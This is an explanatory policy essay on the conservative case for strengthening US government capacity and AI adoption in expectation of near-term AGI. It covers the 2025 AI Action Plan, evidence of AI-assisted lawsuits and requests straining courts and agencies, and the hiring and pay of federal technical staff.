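# The conservative case for state capacity and government AI adoption in response to near-term AGI

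## What state capacity means and who makes the conservative case

Some American conservatives expect that within years AI will be able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, a level of ability known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). They oppose broad AI regulation, but they also want the federal government to become much better at hiring technical staff, buying AI, using it in everyday administration and testing the most powerful models. Their argument rests on state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, whatever its size or aims.

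### A capable state and a large one

A government's capacity differs from its size, as passport renewal shows. A country that employs thousands of clerks to process paper forms may still keep travellers waiting for weeks, while one that lets people renew on a phone may need only a small office. The second government is smaller, at least for this task, and more capable. In *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, the economist Samuel Hammond (2020) complained that Americans could hail a car with a few taps but probably needed pen, paper and a queue to get a new passport. His model was Estonia, where the electronic systems that made taxes and benefits automatic also shrank the public workforce.

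Hammond defined state capacity as the ability to adopt a policy and see it faithfully enacted through "some combination of competence, credibility, and political will." Hammond's example was a campaign in Alberta, Canada, where the agriculture minister proposed in 1951 to rid the province of rats. Officials set up a control zone along the border with Saskatchewan, sent armed inspectors to patrol it, handed out free poison and taught residents to kill rats on sight. The programme worked, and by Hammond's figures it costs $377,000 a year and prevents millions of dollars in damage. The definition applies to bad policies as well as good ones. Hammond noted that similar methods used on people would be evil, and credited Canada's constitutional law, its humane culture and the ministry's narrow remit with keeping that prospect remote.

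Other writers use a slightly more demanding definition. AIER, a free-market institute, defines state capacity broadly as the ability to accomplish intended policy goals. An office may pay every benefit claim correctly and on time, yet the benefit may do little to reduce poverty. Under the narrower definition, that office has state capacity because it carried out its policy, and the fault lies with whoever designed the benefit.

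An older generation of American libertarians saw some advantage in a government that worked badly, reasoning that voters would want less government if dealing with it was painful. Hammond recalled that David Boaz of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wanted to abolish tax withholding because he believed the government could not collect half as much if people had to write a cheque each year.

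In *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, described a position he called "State Capacity Libertarianism". Cowen thought the libertarian movement had hollowed out and that its smarter members had drifted towards this position, which he set out in eleven propositions. He argued that markets are very powerful and deserve credit, but that they also need a state strong enough to protect rights and write workable law for things like intellectual property and the internet. He attributed many American failures to too much regulation, and many others to governments that cannot relieve traffic, do much to improve schools or run a functioning immigration court system.

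Cowen wanted a state that does fewer things and does them well, which gave people on the right a way to ask to improve government without asking to expand it. "A strong state is distinct from a very large or tyrannical state," he wrote, and he thought Denmark, which he counted among the freer and more secure countries, should have a smaller government. He was willing to favour infrastructure, science funding and nuclear power over transfer payments, and said he was not calling for massive regulation of large technology companies.

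State capacity may even help a government shrink. Hammond quoted Cowen's earlier observation that Canada cut federal spending by about 20 percent between 1992 and 1997. Cowen's tentative explanation was that Canadians trusted their leaders enough to believe the cuts were necessary.

Critics on the right answered within days. A Hoover Institution commentary justifiably complained that Cowen's blog post barely developed its eleven assertions. Kling, in *Should libertarians heart state capacity?*, admired the post but recalled a strand of conservatism, represented by the writer Yuval Levin, that sees the state weakening other institutions by taking over their functions. If so, a state that works well could do more harm than a clumsy one. Cowen's position depends on the state keeping to a limited set of tasks, but his propositions include no mechanism for limiting it to them. He does warn that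 rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, as in Japan and Germany in the past. A programme to spread AI through the federal government in a few years would aim for such an increase.

Hammond agreed with most of Cowen's argument but rejected the label "state capacity libertarian." He argued that American libertarianism descends from a romantic picture of settlers resisting the federal government, which makes the label close to a contradiction in terms. Conservatives judge politics by whether it protects civilisation from disorder and do not romanticise weak government, so he called Cowen's idea "a species of conservatism." He also gave technology as a reason for the shift, since AI and social media could make governments and companies far more powerful as well as more efficient. Liberty would then depend on building protections for privacy and civil rights into the technology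 itself.

### The main voices

Hammond wrote that reply while directing poverty and welfare policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's profile page *Samuel Hammond*, he is now director of AI policy and chief economist at the foundation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington. He previously worked as an economist for the Government of Canada and as a graduate fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at Cowen's university. He argues that public institutions will buckle if private organisations adopt AI much faster than government agencies do, a difference in pace called the adoption gap.

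Dean Ball also began at Mercatus, as a research fellow. He then advised on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where, according to his *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). After leaving government, he became a senior fellow at FAI. He was due to start at OpenAI on July 6, 2026, as head of a new team called Strategic Futures. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* lists the team's subjects as catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, labour market disruption, and relations between AI companies and governments.

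Ball's move to OpenAI matters when reading his work because the company has a commercial stake in what the government buys and tests. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, included him in a series on "AI villains." Its *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists his OpenAI post and a continuing non-resident fellowship at FAI. Ball has kept the freedom to write publicly about AI policy, and his support for state power has limits. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued at length against a government monopoly over frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time.

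The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, offers the most detailed list of measures. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* is a brief for Congress and the agencies on hiring AI experts, speeding up adoption, and building offices that can anticipate technical trends. AFPI praises the administration for repealing Biden-era rules, and argues that only the government can comprehensively assess AI for capabilities that bear on national security, coordinate classified threat assessments, and buy and use AI for its own agencies.

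AFPI also proposes "proactive deregulation." AI data centres ran short of power, and AFPI argues that a small office tracking the growth of computing needs could have predicted the shortage years earlier, so that officials could have started removing obstacles to new supply sooner. The example illustrates the conservative case for state capacity because the government would use its own expertise to reduce regulation. However, AFPI has the benefit of hindsight, and somebody with authority would still need to act on a correct forecast.

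Conservatives are not the only ones making these proposals. The Institute for Progress, a non-partisan think tank in Washington, and the proposal *Radical Optionality* recommend similar investments in government expertise without starting from conservative premises.

### The offices and their changing names

Four federal offices would do much of the work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for the agencies, including rules on AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared purchasing. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs personnel policy, including hiring procedures and pay limits. CAISI, a small centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models and helps develop AI standards. The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's primary contact for such testing, according to NIST's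 *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety." By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

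The latest name for AI comes from the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. It directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The official reason is that the old term undersells the technology. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes Trump's blunter explanation: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the full text, connects the change to public hostility, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre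 in their community.

Under the order, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but in a federal document from late 2026 the two-word form can refer to an ordinary chatbot or a program that flags suspicious claims. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or presidential documents, so a plan from 2025 and a memo from October 2026 may use different names for the same technology. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the technology's greater capabilities. Agencies adopted the term quickly. NIST staff modified the institute's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order.

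### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Trump had commissioned it in a January executive order on American dominance in AI. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) observe in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan is not formally binding. Steakin (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions in it in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

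The White House plan starts with deregulation. It calls for OMB to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. Agencies that distribute AI-related funding would consider a state's AI laws and limit funding where those laws might make it less effective. Officials would review Biden-era Federal Trade Commission investigations for legal theories that burden AI innovation. The plan also recommends new exclusions for data centres from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental review of major federal decisions. It accepts some state regulation, saying that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

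The same part of the plan contains a programme for government itself. Its starting point is that slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, now holds AI back more than any shortage of models or tools. The White House made that diagnosis about American industry, with health care as its example, but the federal government is a large, established organisation too. The plan therefore recommends:

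- a council of the agencies' chief AI officers as the main forum for coordinating adoption;
- a talent exchange, with advice from OPM, to lend data scientists and software engineers quickly to agencies that need them;
- a purchasing "toolbox" under GSA, from which any agency could choose among several models that meet privacy and transparency law;
- access to frontier language models, with training, for all federal employees whose work could benefit.

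For the military, the plan calls for a list of priority tasks to automate and a permanent switch to AI wherever the automation succeeds.

The plan also gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, in partnership with the companies that build them. It makes recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for several agencies. These tasks require more AI expertise in government, even as it regulates less. Trump made the same combination in June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that opens by crediting his administration with both "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers and speeding up adoption across government and industry.

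Ball has since explained that he wrote the plan both for Washington in 2025, where few officials took AGI seriously, and for the same people a little later, who he hoped would reread it once they had begun to. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he conceded that the plan reads more like three dozen separate objectives than one strategy, and that he had run out of time to include detailed adoption cases such as hospital records and the veterans' health system. After eleven months, he judged his own list of intended results to be roughly 30 to 40 percent done. He named three successes, in nuclear energy, grid connections and military adoption, of which only the last concerns the government's own use of AI. He also said that senior officials had departed from the plan's spirit, most plainly when they imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

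## Why expecting AGI soon leads some conservatives to want a more capable state

Samuel Hammond set out the argument most fully in three essays in August and September 2023. In the first part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he imagined that everyone suddenly had cheap glasses that could see through walls and clothing. Homes would lose their privacy overnight, even though nobody had broken in. People could learn to live without privacy, line their walls, or ask the state to police the glasses. Hammond expected AI to put institutions in a similar position, because they were designed for a world where information and expertise were expensive. He did not want to pause AI development, and thought faster progress on defensive technology might be the best hope.

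"Leviathan" is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a ruler strong enough to keep the peace. Hammond feared that AI would lead either to a Chinese-style surveillance state or to a state so weak that private organisations took over its work. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) later analysed both dangers in *AGI, governments, and free societies*.

Hammond thought the second danger was more likely in America if government carried on as usual. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, he explained the size of the state by transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding each other, bargaining, and checking that everyone keeps their word. People who live near a polluting factory could in principle negotiate with its owner, but it usually takes less time and money for a government to tax the pollution. When technology changes these costs, it also changes what governments can usefully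 do. Hammond cited research on how the spread of railways and telegraph lines between 1817 and 1905 helped the federal bureaucracy grow by making distant officials easier to monitor.

AI could make monitoring even cheaper, but Hammond expected it to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because private organisations would adopt it faster and face fewer legal limits. For example, the Fifth Amendment protects accused people from having to supply evidence against themselves, but it would not stop a private employer from using a hidden camera and a good enough lie-detection program.

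His case for a more capable state has four steps:

1. AI sharply cuts the cost of requesting records, suing, applying for benefits, and inventing products that need official approval.
2. Agencies and courts process all of this largely by hand, so the work arrives faster than they can clear it.
3. Public functions then fail or move to private firms.
4. Reform takes years, so it has to start before the flood.

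Of the four steps, the last depends most on the belief that AGI is near. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 could accept the other three and still let agencies adjust at their usual pace. In the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond described a scenario in which AI matches humans on most tasks by 2029, and courts and regulators lose control of their workloads between 2032 and 2035.

### Cheaper claims bring more claims

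A tenant with a one-in-ten chance of winning $500 has a claim worth $50 on average. That may not justify a weekend spent learning the rules, but it easily justifies ten minutes with a chatbot. Many public services have relied on the effort of making a claim to keep demand down, even if nobody planned it.

Hammond told a House subcommittee in December 2023 that AI agents would file and appeal requests for government records automatically, that AI lawyers could overwhelm the courts, and that AI accountants would help people complicate their taxes (*Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, 2023). He compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers disable a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. Unlike the hackers, the people involved would be doing nothing wrong, and Hammond called it "appropriate use at an unprecedented scale."

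Federal courts offer the best test so far, because anyone may sue without a lawyer and the courts keep detailed records. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of cases involved people representing themselves. In fiscal year 2025, the share reached 16.8 percent. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas like civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is much of the work. The share hardly changed in fields that need sustained expertise, such as patents.

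Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1 percent of those from 2023, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in lawsuits, because everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But a local policy change is unlikely to explain the rise, since all but six states exceeded their highest pre-AI year.

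Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar change in trend across about 2.8 million filings. The share of cases with a self-represented ("pro se") plaintiff grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

Easier filing has not brought more wins. Cohen-Sasson looked at complaints drafted without a court form and compared those that resembled AI writing with the rest. The AI-like complaints cited much more law, but 61.1 percent ended in dismissal, against 53.6 percent of the others. They also came disproportionately from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, so a few serial litigants cannot explain the pattern. Courts are therefore receiving more polished complaints from newcomers, and someone has to read each one to find out whether it has merit.

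### Busier courts and agencies

Extra filings support Hammond's argument only if they arrive faster than people can process them. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses, orders and other entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158 percent above its pre-AI average. Part of the increase came from a larger number of cases, but each case also had 38 percent more entries. Lawyers seem to have found the new tools useful too, since cases in which both sides had counsel produced 23 percent more entries.

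Yet self-represented cases took no longer to finish than they had before the pandemic, and they ended in much the same ways. Total civil filings in 2025 were about 14 percent above the pre-AI average, a substantial increase that the courts have handled so far. But they have few ways to add capacity if the trend continues. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990. Current judicial guidance also bars judges from drafting opinions with AI.

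Shah and Levy warn that federal agencies could be the next to struggle when they are sued. Writing another motion has become easier for plaintiffs, but answering it has not become easier for agencies. Shah and Levy single out civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals as areas of exposure. Cohen-Sasson's figures only partly support that warning, because the self-represented share rose steeply in civil rights cases but fell in immigration and Social Security cases.

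Evidence from outside the courts is broader but weaker. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for services under strain from AI-assisted requests. (This is Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation.) From 2,288 candidate services, they kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source had attributed a change in demand to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, blamed AI for most of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Brazilian claimants sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. In Japan, officials running a consultation on energy policy resorted to blocking submissions by internet address.

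This evidence is arguably weak. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT was released. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for services where someone had already blamed AI, so their cases cannot show how common flooding is. The researchers may also have missed many cases, since officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not its help with a short online form.

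The evidence from patent offices, which bears directly on the claim about inventions, is even thinner. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. One month's total cannot show whether the increase lasted or how much of it AI caused.

Agencies can also use AI. Hammond's example was the Federal Trade Commission's health care division, where about 30 lawyers police competition across an industry, partly by reading tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails. A language model could pick out the most suspicious ones for a lawyer to check, and Hammond was sure that opposing law firms were already using AI this way. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 flooding cases, though most of the tools handled a single step, such as analysing public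 comments.

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate, so the present evidence supports preparing for heavier demand better than it supports predicting collapse. Their judgment does not refute Hammond, who expected the worst strain in the 2030s.

### From 50 drugs to 500,000

The lawsuits required only chatbots that write well, so even someone who doubts that AGI is near has reason to want courts and benefit offices that can handle more work. Hammond's most dramatic example depends on much stronger AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year, and he asked the House subcommittee whether the agency could manage 500, 5,000 or 50,000. In a panel discussion published by Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, he raised the figure to 500,000.

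That would be a 10,000-fold increase. If each drug took the same effort to review, the agency would need 10,000 times as many reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that one drug takes ten staff-years to review. Fifty drugs would need 500 reviewers, and 500,000 drugs would need five million. Hammond put the whole federal workforce at just under three million. Even if an AI assistant made every reviewer ten times as productive, the agency would still need 500,000 of them.

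Hammond concluded that "getting copilots to FDA officials is not going to cut it." The FDA would need a completely different process, perhaps with very few employees. In practice, it would have to decide which drugs a human needed to examine and what evidence would be enough to approve the rest without human review. Hammond told Congress that government needed reform at the level of "firmware," by which he meant the rules on matters such as purchasing and administrative procedure that determine whether an agency can redesign its work.

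The 500,000 figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast. When Hammond testified, Google DeepMind had just published an AI model that identified 380,000 new stable materials, and he expected discovery in medicine to move at the same pace. But predicting that a compound might work is much easier than showing that it does. Trials need volunteers and time, so many of the new candidates would be held up waiting for patients long before the FDA reviewed them. Even at 500 drug approvals a year, the agency would need either ten times the staff or a process that took a tenth of the effort.

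### When public functions go private

Hammond called his default future "techno-feudalist." In that scenario, the tax authority audits fewer and fewer returns, and patients turn to grey markets for drugs held up in FDA review. Businesses take their disputes to private arbitrators, whose AI judges can rule in an afternoon. The federal government becomes little more than a collection of contracts with companies.

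Hammond cited ride-hailing as a precedent. By his figures, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York City fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and the platforms took over much of the governing of the trade from a public commission. He returned to the idea in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, discussing how falling transaction costs could push people towards private alternatives to government.

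A libertarian might ask what is wrong with that. Most passengers were glad to have Uber, and Hammond remarked that privately owned airports tend to be nicer. TechFreedom's *AI and State Capacity*, a podcast episode about his essays, lists "Collapse as a feature, not a bug" among its topics. People in his own think tank's circle disagree about this too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) opens with its author admitting an "irreconcilable tension between libertarianism and conservatism."

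Hammond, who was an anarchist as a teenager, argued that a patchwork of small private jurisdictions would be vulnerable to conquest, so its members would merge, harmonise their laws and make treaties until they had rebuilt something like the modern state. He also argued that individual rights and the rule of law developed alongside strong central governments, and that private organisations do not have to respect rights in the same way. In his scenario, the rich live in secure enclaves and few others dare to travel beyond the city limits.

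The libertarian reply works better for taxis than for most of the services now under strain. A private arbitrator can usually act only if both sides have agreed to it, and the winner may still need a court to enforce the award. Nobody can buy a disability benefit or a government record from a competing supplier. If the offices that provide these services fail, many people will go without them. Hammond accepts that AI will make some public functions obsolete and that governments should give them up. He objects to losing functions through neglect, without anyone deciding which ones the state should keep.

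There is little sign yet of government functions failing outright. Schmitz and colleagues think an acute breakdown is unlikely, because governments can quickly discourage demand by charging fees, capping requests or making people appear in person. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. Fees may reduce the backlog, but they also deter poorer people with valid claims, and fees for public records make it harder to scrutinise the government. That should trouble conservatives who want a capable state to stay within limits.

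### Whether there is time to wait

If institutions slow AI down, they may also give governments time to adapt. The habits and legal duties that hold back agencies also slow companies and courts, and ordinary people take time to learn what a new tool can do. The court data partly fit this view. Activity within self-represented cases did not climb sharply until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. In 87 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, AI helped people write text with little effort, and people generally did the rest themselves. The evidence does not yet include agents that find a service, fill in its forms and follow up until they get a reply, all without help.

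Slow adoption helps only if government changes faster than demand. A rise of 3 percentage points a year in the share of self-represented litigants is gradual by the technology industry's standards, but very fast for a court system whose last major expansion was in 1990. Schmitz and colleagues note that governments can introduce a fee quickly, while redesigning a service often requires new law and cooperation between agencies, and larger projects can take decades. Of the 84 cases, 13 had led to some redesign, and every change was small. A government that starts late will probably survive, but it will have to rely on fees and restrictions because redesigned services won't be ready.

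They therefore recommend that governments audit which services are most exposed, link those services to digital identity systems to limit how many requests each person can submit, and find out now which responses would be legal. LawAI, a legal research institute, also favours building institutions and legal powers early while avoiding overregulation, on the grounds that nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do.

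According to Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), government is likely to act late by default. When the paper came out, private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, leaving civilian agencies furthest behind. Agencies struggle to attract technical staff and get through their own purchasing procedures. Much of their data is sensitive, scattered across incompatible systems or still on paper. Officials also have little reason to experiment, since they take on risk and get few rewards if it works.

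Forethought expects the gap between companies' and government agencies' use of AI to grow even if the agencies' delay stays the same. If AI's usefulness doubles every year and agencies are always two years behind, then when companies are at 4, agencies are at 1, a difference of 3. Two years later, companies are at 16 and agencies are at 4, a difference of 12. Early adopters also earn money and experience that make the next step easier. Forethought acknowledges that a plateau in AI progress would let agencies catch up.

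Slow adoption of AI could end badly in two ways. Agencies might never catch up, leaving the federal government largely unable to deal with an engineered pandemic, a war or AI systems that nobody could control. Or they might hold back until a crisis or a change of political priorities, and then install very powerful systems in a hurry, with little expertise of their own, little time for testing and perhaps only a few suppliers to bargain with. The risk of a late rush adds to Hammond's argument because it gives cautious people a reason to want adoption to begin early, while mistakes would still do little harm.

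Most of Forethought's recommendations would make AI adoption faster and safer. It wants agencies to hire technical staff, simplify purchasing, and repair their computer and data systems. It also wants them to test AI before using it in high-stakes work, and to keep backup systems and qualified people ready in case automation fails. Some of its advice assumes that these changes will not come in time. Outside auditors or institutions in other countries could prepare to take over some of the government's safety work, and experts could form standby teams for agencies to borrow in an emergency.

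Forethought starts from concern about catastrophe and has no particular attachment to conservative ideas, but it arrives at much the same list of tasks. It also discusses the risks more openly than Hammond did in testimony. It warns that whoever controls the government's AI systems might use them for private ends, and that agencies that depend on a few AI companies may find it harder to oversee those companies. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *The AI Adoption Gap* also appeared, still wanted a more thorough treatment of the downsides, beginning with government dependence on AI.

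When the host of the Statecraft panel asked Hammond what made him hopeful about state capacity, he answered, "The Elon Musk government efficiency commission." Under the second Trump administration, this became the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led for its first four months. DOGE promised in 2025 to modernise federal technology. A year later, Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argued that DOGE's frenetic activity may have made AI harder for agencies to adopt.

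## Hiring and keeping technical staff

An agency needs some technical staff before it can do much with AI, if only to tell good products from bad ones. Federal job adverts have rarely mentioned AI skills. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 technical listings since 2016, of which just over 1,600, or slightly under 3 percent, mentioned AI. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8 percent in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such listings during a hiring drive ordered by President Biden. Listings are only a rough guide to skills, because one listing may fill several posts and a good data scientist may know machine learning even if the advert doesn't mention it. Still, 318 listings in a year is not many for a government of this size.

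### How an agency hires an engineer

Suppose a benefits agency wants a machine-learning engineer to check whether its fraud-detection software flags the right claims. By default the job belongs to the competitive service, the part of the civil service where applicants compete under common rules. The agency advertises the post, personnel staff score and rank the applicants, and a manager chooses from the list. The rules exist to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends, and they give applicants without contacts a fair chance. AFPI thinks rigid rankings and interview quotas now mostly cause delay.

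The agency can skip most of these steps if it has direct-hire authority, which OPM grants where candidates are very scarce or the need is critical. OPM has already approved it for technical AI jobs through 2028, so it is probably the simplest way to hire a permanent engineer. Agencies don't always use it, and only about 33 percent of the AI listings Brookings examined mentioned a faster hiring process, compared with 17 percent of other technical listings. Direct hire also doesn't attract applicants, and AFPI considers attracting them the harder problem.

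Some jobs, known as the excepted service, are exempt from the competitive hiring rules. Two of its categories, Schedule A and Schedule B, let an agency openly recruit a particular person. AFPI suggests that OPM could exempt AI jobs in general, or every job at certain agencies. This would help managers hire engineers they already know are right for the job, but it would also make it easier to hire underqualified friends.

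The agency could also borrow someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres lend it staff for a limited time and share the cost. That works well for a professor with a job to go back to, but most AI engineers work for companies, which the act doesn't cover. The Pentagon has a separate exchange for company employees, which AFPI wants Congress to extend to AI jobs across the government.

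An expert who won't leave a company even for a year can become a special government employee, who keeps the outside job and works for the government for up to 130 days a year, about half of all working days. Such an adviser might spend two weeks studying the fraud software's error rates. But nobody could run the software in such short stints, and the adviser may have a financial interest in the company that sold it.

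### Pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office staff, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. The Executive Schedule, which covers a small number of mostly Senate-confirmed posts, went up to $250,600. AFPI compares these limits with industry, "where even median software engineers earn over $500,000."

That last figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from technology workers, and AFPI gives no date for it. AFPI's chart labels it as median pay at AI companies, which pay far more than most employers of software engineers. Totals on Levels.fyi generally include stock and bonuses, while the federal limits in the chart apply to salary. The comparison is reasonable for the specialists CAISI needs to test frontier models, who could otherwise work for the companies that build them. But it exaggerates the pay gap for an engineer who would otherwise maintain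 software at an insurance company.

Agencies can add a bonus of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent if OPM agrees, but a General Schedule employee's total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. An engineer at the top of the scale could receive the full 25 percent, or $48,800, and earn $244,000. A 50 percent bonus would take the total to $292,800, which is $42,200 over the limit. OPM can lift the limit for a particular job through "critical position pay," and AFPI suggests doing so for certain AI roles.

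AFPI also proposes a new power to hire "Highly Qualified AI Experts." It would copy a Pentagon programme, dating from a 2003 bill, that lets the Secretary hire a limited number of experts outside the federal hiring rules and pay them more than the normal range for comparable jobs. Agency heads or chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 people this way. If all 41 agencies that reported AI uses in 2025 filled every place, the government would gain 820 experts. The small quota limits the cost and the scope for favouritism, and 20 good people could make a big difference to an agency that has almost none. But Congress would not necessarily fund these hires, and an agency with a tight budget may be unable to match a $500,000 offer even when the law allows it.

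A candidate from an AI company would give up more than salary to join the government. Much of that person's wealth may be in company stock, and AFPI points out that the move can mean selling most of it to avoid a conflict of interest. Some candidates may also dislike the workplace. AFPI cites a finding that in 2018 government technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one.

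### The Tech Force

In December 2025, OPM announced the U.S. Tech Force, a program to place about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists in federal agencies. According to AFPI, more than 35,000 people expressed interest within a month. OPM screens applicants and puts those who pass on a shared certificate, a list from which many agencies can hire without repeating the first stages. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* describes three such lists, containing 353 software engineers, 201 data scientists and 163 others, mainly product managers. The Treasury's chief information officer said he had already recruited more than 100 people from them and that the pool was probably the strongest the government had ever assembled.

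These people took longer to start work. In May 2026, about 200 had been hired but only about 10 had started, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. The number at work rose to about 60 in June. On November 17, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put it at "just about 500 engineers," half of the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor thought the programme was going really well, and an OPM spokesperson insisted that it would reach its goal.

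Central screening evidently removed one delay but left others. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that onboarding still took a long time after the Tech Force had supplied a candidate. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that the preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. The post led to Waterman being placed temporarily on administrative leave. The Tech Force will have trouble improving if officials become reluctant to say what slows hiring.

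AFPI wants Congress to give the Tech Force $50 million so that OPM can cover a third of each fellow's salary, which agencies now pay in full. For 1,000 fellows, that comes to $50,000 each and implies an average salary of $150,000. That average is plausible for young engineers, since it is well below the General Schedule limit of $195,200. If every fellow earned the limit, OPM's share would be about $65 million a year. At current numbers, with only 500 fellows earning $150,000 each, it would be $25 million a year, so the $50 million would last two years. The subsidy would encourage agencies to take fellows, but it would not speed up background checks.

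The Tech Force also borrows managers from technology companies. They take unpaid leave and may keep stock that they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has approved this arrangement. In May, the Tech Force had more than 15 candidates for these roles. Partner companies nominate employees for temporary service, provide training and promise to help fellows find private-sector jobs afterwards. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* lists OpenAI, xAI, Google Public Sector and Palantir among the partners. The stock arrangement removes an obstacle to recruitment, but it also means that a manager may be choosing software for the government while waiting for shares in a company that sells it.

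AFPI would go further with a "Tech Force Reserve." Its members would be special government employees, so they could keep their company jobs. AFPI proposes starting at the Pentagon, with $100 million for pay and security clearances. A reserve could bring in people no federal salary would attract, and reservists with clearances would be available quickly in an emergency. It seems less useful for everyday administration, because an agency would still need permanent staff to assign the reservists work and maintain it after they left.

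The main programme has a milder version of that problem. If 1,000 fellows each stay for two years, OPM has to recruit 500 a year to keep the number steady, and each departing fellow takes some knowledge of how an agency's systems work. The Brookings researcher behind the job-listing figures argued in TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* that technologists can accomplish only so much in a few years, and called for proper career ladders. Fellows may apply to stay, and a House bill from November 2026 would give them a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

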